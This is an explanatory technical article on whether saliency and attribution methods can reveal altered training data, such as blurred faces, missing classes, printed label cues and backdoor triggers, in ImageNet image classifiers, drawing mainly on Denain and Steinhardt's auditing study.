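# Whether attribution methods can detect subtle shifts in the training data of image classifiers

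## What a training-data shift is and what a saliency map shows

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers fit its parameters to a large set of labeled pictures and then measure its accuracy on pictures they held back. Two classifiers can have nearly the same accuracy and still differ in what they learned. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) trained a common network design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and again on a copy with the faces blurred. The first version correctly classified 75.5 percent of the original test images, and the second 75.0 percent of the blurred ones. Blurring lowered accuracy on the class "harmonica" by almost nine percentage points on average across the designs the researchers tried, but someone who received only the second model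 and its overall score would have little reason to suspect that the training data had changed.

Attribution methods might reveal such a difference. They attribute a model's output to parts of the input image, usually as a heat map, and developers use them to look for faults that an accuracy figure does not show. Most of the controlled experiments on whether these heat maps reveal altered training data date from 2018 to 2022 and used convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image and combine the results in many layers.

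### Changes in the training data

In mathematical terms a classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image $x$ (a list of pixel values) and returns one number for each class. These numbers are the logits. A further step can convert them into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The parameters $\theta$ come from training, which searches for the values that minimize a loss $L$, a measure of error on the training images and their labels:

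$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$$

The training distribution is the source of those images and labels. It determines which kinds of picture occur, how often, and with which label. A training-data shift is a systematic difference between the data used in training and the data that should have been used. The more familiar term "distribution shift" usually means a change in the images that a finished model receives in use. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) classifies these faults by the stage at which they occur. A defect in the training data changes $\theta$ through the minimization above, while an unusual test image changes only the $x$ in $f_\theta(x)$. An auditor looking for a training-data shift may therefore be testing a faulty model on ordinary images.

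Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, sort abnormal models by how much their ordinary test accuracy drops. A stark anomaly lowers it. Models trained on images with added random noise, for example, scored at most 40 percent on clean ImageNet, so the fault is obvious without a saliency map. A subtle anomaly leaves ordinary accuracy almost intact and changes behaviour only on certain inputs. If developers leave every picture of a backpack out of the training data, the model gets every backpack wrong, but its accuracy on a test set with a thousand equal-sized classes falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

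The share of training images changed matters as well as the kind of change. When Denain and Steinhardt printed the number of the correct class in the corner of every training image, accuracy on ordinary test images fell sharply. When they printed it on a tenth of the images, the drop nearly disappeared.

The printed number is a spurious cue, an image property that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Google PAIR's 2022 interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* has a simpler example. It compares two cat-and-dog classifiers, one of which was trained on a set where all the cat pictures had a watermark. The two models perform about equally well on test images with the same watermarks, but the watermark model labels almost everything a dog in a collection without this pattern. A watermark is a visible cue, a distinct pattern in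 a definite place. Blur or a slight change of hue can predict a label just as well, but such a non-visible cue has no outline that a viewer would notice. A backdoor is a cue that an attacker plants on purpose. The attacker adds a small trigger pattern to some training images and gives them all the same chosen label, so that the trigger later produces that label on any picture.

### How the maps are computed

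A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image an importance value for one class, normally the class the model predicted. Below, $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$.

The oldest and simplest map is the input gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented as a "class saliency map":

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when one pixel value increases slightly. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the software merges three derivatives into one shade. Such display choices affect the picture considerably. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that taking the absolute values of the gradients gave clearer maps on ImageNet, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark background produce gradients of opposite sign. They also capped the values at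 the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map black.

Raw gradients look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues showed that the derivative for a single pixel can swing widely between two images that no human could tell apart, and they proposed averaging the map over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

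SmoothGrad worked well with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little further visible difference. The same averaging works on top of other gradient methods, which is why the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) treats SmoothGrad as an extension rather than a separate method.

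Averaging over nearby images does not cure another defect of gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to the only input there is. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, moves in a straight line to the actual image and adds up the gradients on the way:

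$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property with the name completeness. A picture of two pixels is enough to check it. Let the logit be the smaller of the two values, $f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and image $(1,3)$. The points on the line are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, and the first value is the smaller one all the way. The derivative is therefore 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second at every step:

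$$\text{IG}_1 = (1-0)\times 1 = 1, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = (3-0)\times 0 = 0$$

The attributions sum to 1, which equals $f(1,3) - f(0,0)$. For a real network, the software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the attribution total each time.

Different maps can satisfy completeness. The Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing a joint cost, switches the pixels from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each pixel's effect on the output over all orders. In the example, the output rises only at the second switch, and each pixel comes second in half of the orders, so each gets one half. These shares also add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is "somewhat subjective". They argue, however, that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its family that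 treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and derive the method from different sets of axioms.

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ matters more to an auditor in practice because it is zero wherever the image equals the baseline. With a black baseline, a pure black tag on a photograph gets no attribution, even if the model relies on it heavily.

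Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the gradient calculation itself. Most convolutional networks contain ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. If $g$ is the gradient that arrives at such a unit from the layer above, the ordinary calculation passes on $g$ where $z>0$ and zero elsewhere. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero:

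$$g_{\text{out}} = \mathbf 1[z>0]\;\mathbf 1[g>0]\; g$$

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes guided backpropagation as a combination of two earlier masking rules. Its maps are sharp, but they are not the gradient of the model's logit, and the maps for two different classes in the same photograph can look almost identical.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, criticized Guided Backpropagation on that last point and proposed a map that depends strongly on the class. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids $A^k$, the feature maps, each showing where in the image one learned feature is active. The method averages the gradient over each grid of $Z$ cells to get a weight, then adds the grids up with those weights:

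$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The maximum removes regions that count against the class. The resulting map is coarse. In the VGG network it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 input. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail inside the regions that Grad-CAM selects. It enlarges the grid to the image size and multiplies it pixel by pixel by the Guided Backpropagation map, which gives $\text{up}(L^c)\odot \text{GBP}(x)$.

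Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the logit and distributes it backwards through the layers. A neuron $i$ with output $a_i$ receives relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ and $z_j$ is the total input of $j$. A neuron that supplies 30 percent of the input of $j$ thus gets 30 percent of its relevance. Variants add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions differently. In a network with only ReLU units the plain rule gives the same map as the gradient multiplied by the pixel value.

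LIME and SHAP do without gradients. LIME divides the picture into perhaps fifty segments, makes a thousand or so copies with random segments altered, and fits a simple model $g$ to the classifier's outputs on them by minimizing $L(f,g) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ measures the misfit on the copies and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. With a linear $g$, the coefficient of a segment is its importance. SHAP uses a similar fit to approximate the Shapley value

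$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

in which $\pi$ runs over all orders of the $n$ features and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$. The exact sum is out of reach for images, since even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has $10{,}000!$ orders.

Two related techniques produce outputs other than saliency maps. Feature visualization generates an artificial image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, layer or class, and training-data attribution identifies the training examples that contributed to a prediction.

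### What it means to detect a shift

A single map shows a viewer where the importance values are high. To find out whether the map is abnormal she has to compare it with something, and the experiments mostly use one of two measures. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images $u$ and $v$ window by window through their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{uv}$:

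$$\text{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + k_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + k_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+k_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+k_2)}$$

The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero, and identical images score 1. LPIPS feeds both images into a pretrained neural network and measures the distance between their activations in several layers, so identical images score 0 and more different images score higher. Denain and Steinhardt chose LPIPS because it agrees well with human judgements of similarity, but researchers established that agreement on photographs, which look rather different from heat maps.

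"Detect" can refer to several tasks. Strictly, detection means judging whether the model as a whole is abnormal, for instance because its maps differ more from those of normally trained models than the normal maps differ from each other. Localization means picking out the images on which an abnormal model behaves differently. (In computer vision, the word often means finding an object within an image.) Diagnosis means identifying the change. For the model with blurred faces, detection would show that the model is abnormal, localization would pick out harmonica images that contain people, and diagnosis would establish that somebody blurred the faces. An auditor can detect a change without being able to diagnose it, but she needs the diagnosis to repair the data.

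Researchers usually measure localization with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three affected images have abnormality scores of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9, and two unaffected images have 1.0 and 0.8. The affected image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. The AUROC is less precise in small samples, so with 40 images of each sort, Denain and Steinhardt treat anything between 0.4 and 0.6 as indistinguishable from chance.

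How hard it is to detect a shift depends on what the auditor already suspects. If she suspects watermarks, she can draw a rectangle around the watermark and count how many of the most salient pixels fall inside it, as Google PAIR do with the top 0.5 percent of gradient values. She can also paste the watermark onto pictures of dogs and see whether the predictions change, which doesn't require a saliency map. If she doesn't suspect anything specific, she can't run either test. She has to notice the cue among everything else the maps highlight, and her sample has to include images that contain it. An experiment in which the participants know about the watermark beforehand therefore measures how well maps help people confirm a suspicion, which is much easier than finding an unknown cue.

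## How altered training images change what a classifier learns

A saliency map can reveal a change in the training data only if the change altered the model. How the change affects the model depends mainly on what it does to the relation between image and label. For example, heavy JPEG compression of every training image removes fine detail from all classes, so the network must learn to classify images without it, whereas compressing only the cat images lets the network use signs of compression to recognize cats.

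Let $c$ be the property that the alteration gives an image, and $y$ the image's label. If the alteration affects all classes alike, $P(y \mid c) = P(y)$, so knowing $c$ doesn't help predict the label. If the alteration is correlated with certain labels, $P(y \mid c)$ differs from $P(y)$, and using $c$ lowers the network's loss. Leaving out class $k$ instead sets $P(y = k)$ to zero, so the network no longer has to tell that class from the others.

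### Alterations applied to every class

Yang and colleagues blurred faces throughout ImageNet, which altered some classes much more than others. They ran Amazon's face detector on 1.43 million images and paid crowd workers to correct the results, finding 562,626 faces in 17 percent of the images. Faces appear in 97.5 percent of the bridegroom images but only 0.1 percent of the images of the rock beauty, a saltwater fish. The researchers then trained 15 network designs, three times each, on the original images, on the blurred images and on a version with a grey patch over every face. Average accuracy was 70.0, 69.4 and 69.1 percent, respectively. They tested each network on the same kind of images it was trained on, so the lower accuracy on altered images could come from what the network failed to learn, from what the test images no longer show, or from both.

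Accuracy fell most for objects that people hold or wear close to the face. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-ranked, fell 8.7 points for masks, slightly more for harmonicas, and 6.0 points for snorkels. Faces cover 25 to 31 percent of the object's area in these classes. Across all 1,000 classes, the correlation between that coverage and the drop in accuracy was 0.46, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

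Some of the largest changes had little to do with faces. Accuracy on "Eskimo dog" fell from 50.8 to 38.0 percent and accuracy on "Siberian husky" rose from 46.3 to 63.2 percent, although most pictures of both breeds contain no human face. The dogs look so alike that the choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and the networks trained on blurred images chose "Siberian husky" more often. Top-5 accuracy barely changed for either breed. An auditor who ranked the classes by their change in top-1 accuracy would find both breeds near the top of the list but learn nothing about faces from them.

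The networks' learned features seem to have changed little. Yang and colleagues trained some of the networks further on four other tasks. On a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, a ResNet-18 reached 55.0 percent whether it had been pretrained on original or blurred ImageNet pictures, against 36.9 percent without any ImageNet training. Object detection scores were also nearly identical. Blurring had no consistent effect even on recognizing facial attributes, such as a smile or glasses, in portraits. AlexNet lost almost five points, ResNet-50 gained eight and ResNet-18 stayed the same. The researchers suggest that ImageNet training supplies low-level features that are not specific to faces, and that the further training adds the rest. The further training may also have repaired some of the damage from blurring.

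In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, using an algorithm that keeps the outlines and replaces the textures. This removes information from every image, whereas blurring faces removes it from only a small part of some. In the repainted images, textures such as fur and scales no longer predict the label, but shape still does. To check this, they trained networks that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. These reached 70.0 percent top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and 10.0 percent on the stylized version.

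Researchers made 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, to test which cues a full network used. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape in 22 percent of cases and the texture in the rest. After training on stylized images, it chose the shape in 81 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for human participants. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common among both people and networks.

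The stylized network stands out because its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 60.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for the normal network. Training on a mix of stylized and ordinary images raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, and a final round of training on ordinary images raised it to 76.7 percent, slightly above the normal network. Such a final round can also reverse the shape bias that stylized images produce. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports a shape bias of 81.4 percent for a ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images, and a texture bias of 79.7 percent for the same network after further training on ImageNet. An auditor who receives the finished model may therefore find little trace of its earlier training.

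Noise makes fine detail unreliable. If developers add random noise to each training image, small differences between pixels stop being informative, and the network has to use patterns large enough to survive. Adversarial training replaces the random noise with the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ that an algorithm can find within a size limit $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

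This makes any feature that a change of size $\epsilon$ can reverse a poor guide to the label. One might expect the network to concentrate on the object as a result, but Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, found the opposite. They had workers mark the object in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures and then, on the test pictures, added noise either to the object alone or to the background alone. From the accuracy under object noise, $a_{fg}$, the accuracy under background noise, $a_{bg}$, and their mean $\bar a$, they computed a relative foreground sensitivity:

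$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

A model with 60 percent accuracy under object noise and 80 percent under background noise gets a score of $0.2/0.6$, or about 0.33. A score of zero means that both kinds of noise reduce accuracy equally. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of all the groups, far below ordinary ResNets, and the size limit $\epsilon$ on the adversarial perturbations made little difference. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when the researchers greyed out the background. *The shape and simplicity biases* describes an adversarially trained ResNet as biased towards shape, so a network can rely on outlines, including many that do not belong to the object. Moayeri and colleagues added random noise only at test time, so their result doesn't extend to networks trained on noisy images.

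### A class left out

Denain and Steinhardt trained three models on ImageNet, leaving a different class out of the training data for each: backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel. They chose the spaniel because they expected its absence to be harder to notice among ImageNet's many dogs. Each model's accuracy on its missing class dropped to zero.

The structure of a classifier accounts for the zero. All layers except the last compute one list of features $h(x)$, which every class shares, and each class has its own weights only in the last layer:

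$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a training image pushes the logit of class $k$ by

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = \mathbf 1[y=k] - p_k(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the class. Only pictures of class $k$ make this positive. Without them every push is downwards, and the class never wins. The features $h(x)$, on the other hand, still receive updates from the 999 other classes. Other bags have straps and other dogs have floppy ears. If most features serve several classes in this way, removing one class costs the network only the few that no other class needs.

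The evidence for that condition is indirect. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Moayeri and colleagues found a neuron whose Grad-CAM maps overlapped the floppy ears of dogs. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged about 0.5 on pictures not used to find the neuron. Such a neuron could help the network recognize many breeds. Yang and colleagues' scene results are also consistent with the condition, since features learned from 1,000 mostly object classes helped to tell bedrooms from restaurants. A direct test would compare the features of networks trained with and without a class. Denain and Steinhardt had such networks, but they compared visualizations rather than the features themselves.

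### Cues that come with a class

A classifier can learn a cue that correlates with a label alongside the ordinary features. When Denain and Steinhardt printed the class number on every training image, their network could get the label by reading the number and needed little else. When only a tenth of the images had the number, the network still had to classify the rest by their content. It learned to do both, but ordinary test images only test whether it can classify by content. Backdoors have the same effect. Denain and Steinhardt's six backdoored networks lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, but misclassified nearly every image that contained the trigger.

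*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examines image properties that, unlike a printed number, people usually can't see. A visual encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, which developers use to build classifiers or search engines. The researchers compressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet pictures at random settings, then trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the output of each of 47 encoders. This worked best with encoders that learn to match pictures to captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. For some of these, the classifier identified the JPEG setting correctly more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing among the six options. Several ordinary supervised classifiers, mostly of the ConvNeXt design, also retained traces of the processing.

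Cameras leave weaker traces. Ramos and colleagues masked 95 percent of each photograph to keep a classifier from inferring the camera from the subject. With every caption-trained encoder, the classifier still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera more than 20 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. With some encoders, its accuracy exceeded 30 percent.

A network can store a trace without using it, so the researchers also tested whether the traces affected predictions. They labeled each test picture by the most similar pictures in a reference set. Accuracy was about as good when compression settings varied at random across the reference set as when all the pictures had the same setting. When the setting correlated with the label, accuracy changed considerably. It rose if the reference pictures that shared the test picture's compression came from its own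 class, and fell if they came from other classes. Sharpening and resizing had smaller effects, and the interpolation method used in resizing had almost none. This is good evidence that an alteration's relation to the label matters more than the alteration itself. However, the design was extreme, with a separate reference set for each test picture, and the researchers did not retrain the encoders. The experiment shows that compression can rival content in the features a network already has, but it does not measure how much a network would come to depend on compression if it correlated with the training labels.

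Randomly altering images during training weakens these traces. Ramos and colleagues trained a caption-based encoder with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. The alterations made processing settings much harder to recover, and camera settings somewhat harder. But alterations cannot fully explain why some encoders store less of this information, because the SigLIP encoders store less about compression than CLIP even though both train on captions without heavy alterations.

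Compression, sharpening and resizing all change a picture's spatial frequencies. A Fourier transform expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes of brightness (low frequencies) to fine stripes and edges (high frequencies). A classifier may need only a small share of these frequencies. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) removed one frequency at a time from pictures in ten ImageNet classes and measured how much the loss rose. For each class, they then kept only the 5 percent of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. A ResNet-18 still recognized 80 percent of the zebras from these frequencies alone, but it also classified 12 percent of the pictures from the other nine classes as zebras when they were filtered in the same way.

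They call such a set of frequencies a frequency shortcut. Training on stylized pictures removed the zebra shortcut but produced one for Siamese cats. The network trained on them recognized 98 percent of the filtered Siamese cat pictures, but it also labeled 55 percent of all other filtered pictures as Siamese cats. Given so many false positives, the network may have defaulted to "Siamese cat" for pictures unlike anything in its training set.

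In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) cut the computing time for such a search on all 1,000 ImageNet classes from about a year to nine days by testing large blocks of frequencies first and then refining the search within the best ones. They found frequency shortcuts, mostly textures, in convolutional networks and in transformers, a newer design that compares all parts of an image with each other. Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than the rest on ordinary test images and on images with noise, blur or weather effects, so the usual tests reward the shortcut. These classes had lower accuracy than the rest only on cartoons, paintings and similar renditions. However, the criterion counts only how many pictures of the class the network recognizes after filtering, so a network that assigns all odd pictures to one class would also meet it.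 The most extreme case was "window screen", where a ResNet-18 recognized 66 percent of the complete pictures and 94 percent of the filtered ones.

Most of these shortcuts arose from training on unaltered photographs. Compressing or resizing the pictures of one class differently from the rest would give the network another cue of a kind it already uses.

### Which of two cues the network uses

Most altered pictures still show the object, so the planted cue competes with one that also predicts the label. A small calculation shows what can decide the outcome. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each picture consist of two numbers, $x_1 = ay$ and $x_2 = by$. Both predict the label perfectly, but if $a$ is larger than $b$, the first differs more between the classes. Take a linear classifier $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with the loss $\log(1+e^{-yf})$ and weights that start at zero. Under gradient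 descent in very small steps, the weights grow as

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = a\,s, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = b\,s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,aw_1+bw_2}}$$

The weights therefore stay in the ratio $a:b$, and their contributions to the logit, $aw_1$ and $bw_2$, are in the ratio $a^2:b^2$. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the stronger cue supplies 90 percent of the logit. As the classifier becomes more confident, the common factor $s$ shrinks, which slows the growth of both weights without changing their ratio.

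The weight of a strong cue can grow fastest at first even when the cue is sometimes wrong. Suppose $x_1$ has the correct sign in only 90 percent of the pictures. Its weight then starts growing at a rate of $0.8 \times 3/2 = 1.2$, while the weight of the perfectly reliable $x_2$ starts at a rate of 0.5. Later, the pictures where $x_1$ is wrong account for most of the remaining loss, and training slowly shifts weight to $x_2$. How much a network relies on each cue can therefore depend on when its developers stop training. If a tag appears in only a tenth of the pictures, its weight starts growing a tenth as fast as it would if the tag appeared in all of them, but if the tag never appears with the wrong label, no training picture reduces that weight.

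Deep networks are not linear, but experiments broadly agree with this account. Earlier work on regression, where a network predicts a quantity rather than a class, had found that networks learn low frequencies first. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this for classification with four artificial datasets. In each, one class contained frequencies from a single band, which was the lowest band in one dataset and the highest in another. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four, within the first 500 training steps, so the order of learning depended on how distinctive the band was. Among the photographs, the network learned zebras and hummingbirds early. Zebra pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures are weak at almost all frequencies.

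A cue learned early can also keep the network from learning much else. The network classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with high confidence, and it mistook a horse for an ox. These are single pictures, but the network also performed very poorly on a new test set with drawings and sculptures of horses, which have a zebra's shape without the stripes. Using a larger network does not reliably prevent this. ResNet-50 depended less on the zebra frequencies but learned a shortcut for airliners.

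On this account, a high-contrast tag that looks the same in every picture is about as strong as a cue can be. A slight change of hue is a much weaker cue, and a network would rely on it mainly when the object itself is hard to recognize.

### What an ideal saliency map would show

If a map showed each region's exact importance for the logit, and an auditor could compare the altered model's map with a normal model's map of the same picture, a tag or backdoor trigger would stand out as a bright spot wherever it occurred. Maps of pictures without it would look normal. In the two-cue calculation, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the exact importance of each cue, assigning 90 percent of the logit to the stronger cue and 10 percent to the weaker.

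Training on blurred faces should change the attribution map for a photograph of somebody playing the harmonica, presumably by moving importance from the mouth to the hands or the surroundings, and should not affect the map for a fish. Yang and colleagues show a few Grad-CAM maps in which the highlighted region misses the harmonica or the mask, but the faces in those pictures were also blurred, which could also explain the misses. Training on stylized images should move importance from surface texture to outlines in almost every picture.

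After adversarial training, attribution methods should assign more importance to the background. Moayeri and colleagues tested this with Grad-CAM and found that the highlighted regions overlapped with the object about equally in all their models, even though the models differed greatly in the noise test. At least one popular method can therefore miss a change even when it affects which parts of the image the classifier uses.

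If a class is missing from the training data, the attribution maps for other classes should hardly change. If the missing class is "backpack", a picture of a backpack would get a map for whichever class now scores highest, perhaps "purse", and the map would correctly highlight the straps and fabric that support that prediction. It would not show that the right class is missing. If the classifier has learned to use compression or hue as a cue, the importance should spread thinly over all the regions that carry the trace. For a frequency shortcut, an ideal map would have to assign importance to frequencies instead of pixels, and the change would then appear as a few bright points.

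## Comparing a suspect model's maps with those of normally trained models

An auditor who has the intended training data can train normal models and check whether the suspect model's maps differ from theirs. In 2022, Denain and Steinhardt tested this approach on 24 models they knew to be abnormal. They wanted to know whether the maps could be used to detect that a model is abnormal and to identify the images on which it behaves differently.

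### Models, methods and test images

All the models were ResNet-50s. Twelve were reference models, trained on ordinary ImageNet with the same settings but different random seeds. The 24 abnormal models fell into seven types. Three were trained on images with added noise, six were trained adversarially, one was trained on stylized images, and six contained backdoors. Four were trained on data in which 100, 50, 30 or 10 percent of the images had a class number printed on them. Three were trained without one of the classes, and one was trained on images with blurred faces.

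For the backdoors, printed numbers, missing classes and blurred faces, the researchers used the same training recipe as for the reference models, so only the data and the seed differed. They took the noise-trained and adversarially trained models from other research groups, whose training settings may also have differed, so some of the difference in those models' maps could come from the settings.

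The researchers computed Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM maps, always for the class that the model itself predicted. They also made Caricatures, a kind of feature visualization that starts from a photograph. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ for the photograph $x$, its caricature is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'}\; h_\ell(x')\cdot h_\ell(x)$$

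The product is large when the artificial picture $x'$ strongly activates the same features as the photograph. The resulting caricature exaggerates whatever the layer responds to. The researchers made caricatures for seven layers and averaged the scores. A caricature doesn't depend on the predicted class, so it gives a rough indication of whether the features themselves have changed.

To test detection, they drew 50 random images from the ImageNet test set. These were ordinary pictures, without printed numbers or backdoor triggers.

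### The anomaly score

Let $z$ be the suspect model's map for an image $x$, and let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the reference models' maps for the same image. The anomaly score is the suspect's average distance from the reference maps, divided by the average distance among the reference maps:

$$A(x)=\frac{\bar d_{\text{suspect}}}{\bar d_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \bar d_{\text{suspect}}=\frac{d(z,z_1)+\dots+d(z,z_n)}{n}, \qquad \bar d_{\text{ref}}=\binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{j<k} d(z_j,z_k)$$

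The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which Denain and Steinhardt computed with the AlexNet network and then, as a check, with VGG and SqueezeNet. A score of 1 means the suspect's map is as far from the reference maps as those maps typically are from each other. The researchers averaged the score over the 50 images and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than that of every reference model.

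For example, with three reference models, A, B and C, and a single image, the distance between maps might be 0.20 for A and B, 0.30 for A and C, and 0.40 for B and C, an average of 0.30. If the distances from the suspect's map to these three maps are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36, an average of 0.33, the suspect's score is 0.33/0.30 = 1.10.

The rule also requires a score for each reference model. Applied literally, the formula compares model A's map with the maps of A, B and C, and the distance from A to itself is zero, which lowers the average. The table shows the scores with and without this zero.

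| Model | Score without the zero | Score with the zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| Suspect | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Without the zero, the suspect scores lower than C and goes undetected. Including the zero lowers the reference scores enough that the suspect scores higher than all three models and counts as abnormal, although no map has changed. The zero multiplies each reference score by $(n-1)/n$, which is 2/3 for three reference models and 11/12 for twelve. The effect is smaller with twelve but could still change the result in close cases.

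Denain and Steinhardt don't state whether they left the zero out, either in the paper or in the README of *auditing-vis*, their released code, which only names the scripts that compute the scores. However, they also published the models, the maps and the individual scores, so readers can easily check. The twelve reference scores for any image must average exactly 1 if the zero was left out, and 11/12, or about 0.92, if it was included.

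The results suggest that the researchers left the zero out. If they had included it, a suspect with an ordinary score of 1 would be flagged as abnormal unless one of the reference models was at least 9 percent farther from the others than average. But no method flagged the blurred-face model or any missing-class model in the main analysis. Even if the researchers did include the zero, it could only have added detections, so it cannot explain why the methods missed those four models.

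The rule also produces false alarms. A thirteenth normal model would have roughly a one in thirteen chance of having the highest score in the group, so the rule would count about 8 percent of normal models as abnormal, even without the zero.

### Which abnormal models the methods detected

The table shows how many models of each type Denain and Steinhardt detected with each method, using the AlexNet version of LPIPS.

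| Change in training | Models | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stylized images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
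| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods detected nearly all of the models trained with noise, stylized images or adversarial training, which the study classes as stark anomalies. As the noise got stronger, the noise-trained models' maps looked less like normal ones and their scores rose. Detecting these models has little practical use, since the accuracy of most of them already reveals a problem, but it shows that the score responds to large changes.

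Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM missed only the model with the mildest adversarial training. Its perturbations had a size limit of 0.01, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, and the change is spread evenly over the image, each value changes by less than a hundredth of one brightness step, so the model may have been almost normal. This model also came from another group, so the misses suggest that different training settings alone do not trigger the three methods. Integrated Gradients and Caricatures detected the model, but they may have responded to the settings, the perturbations or both.

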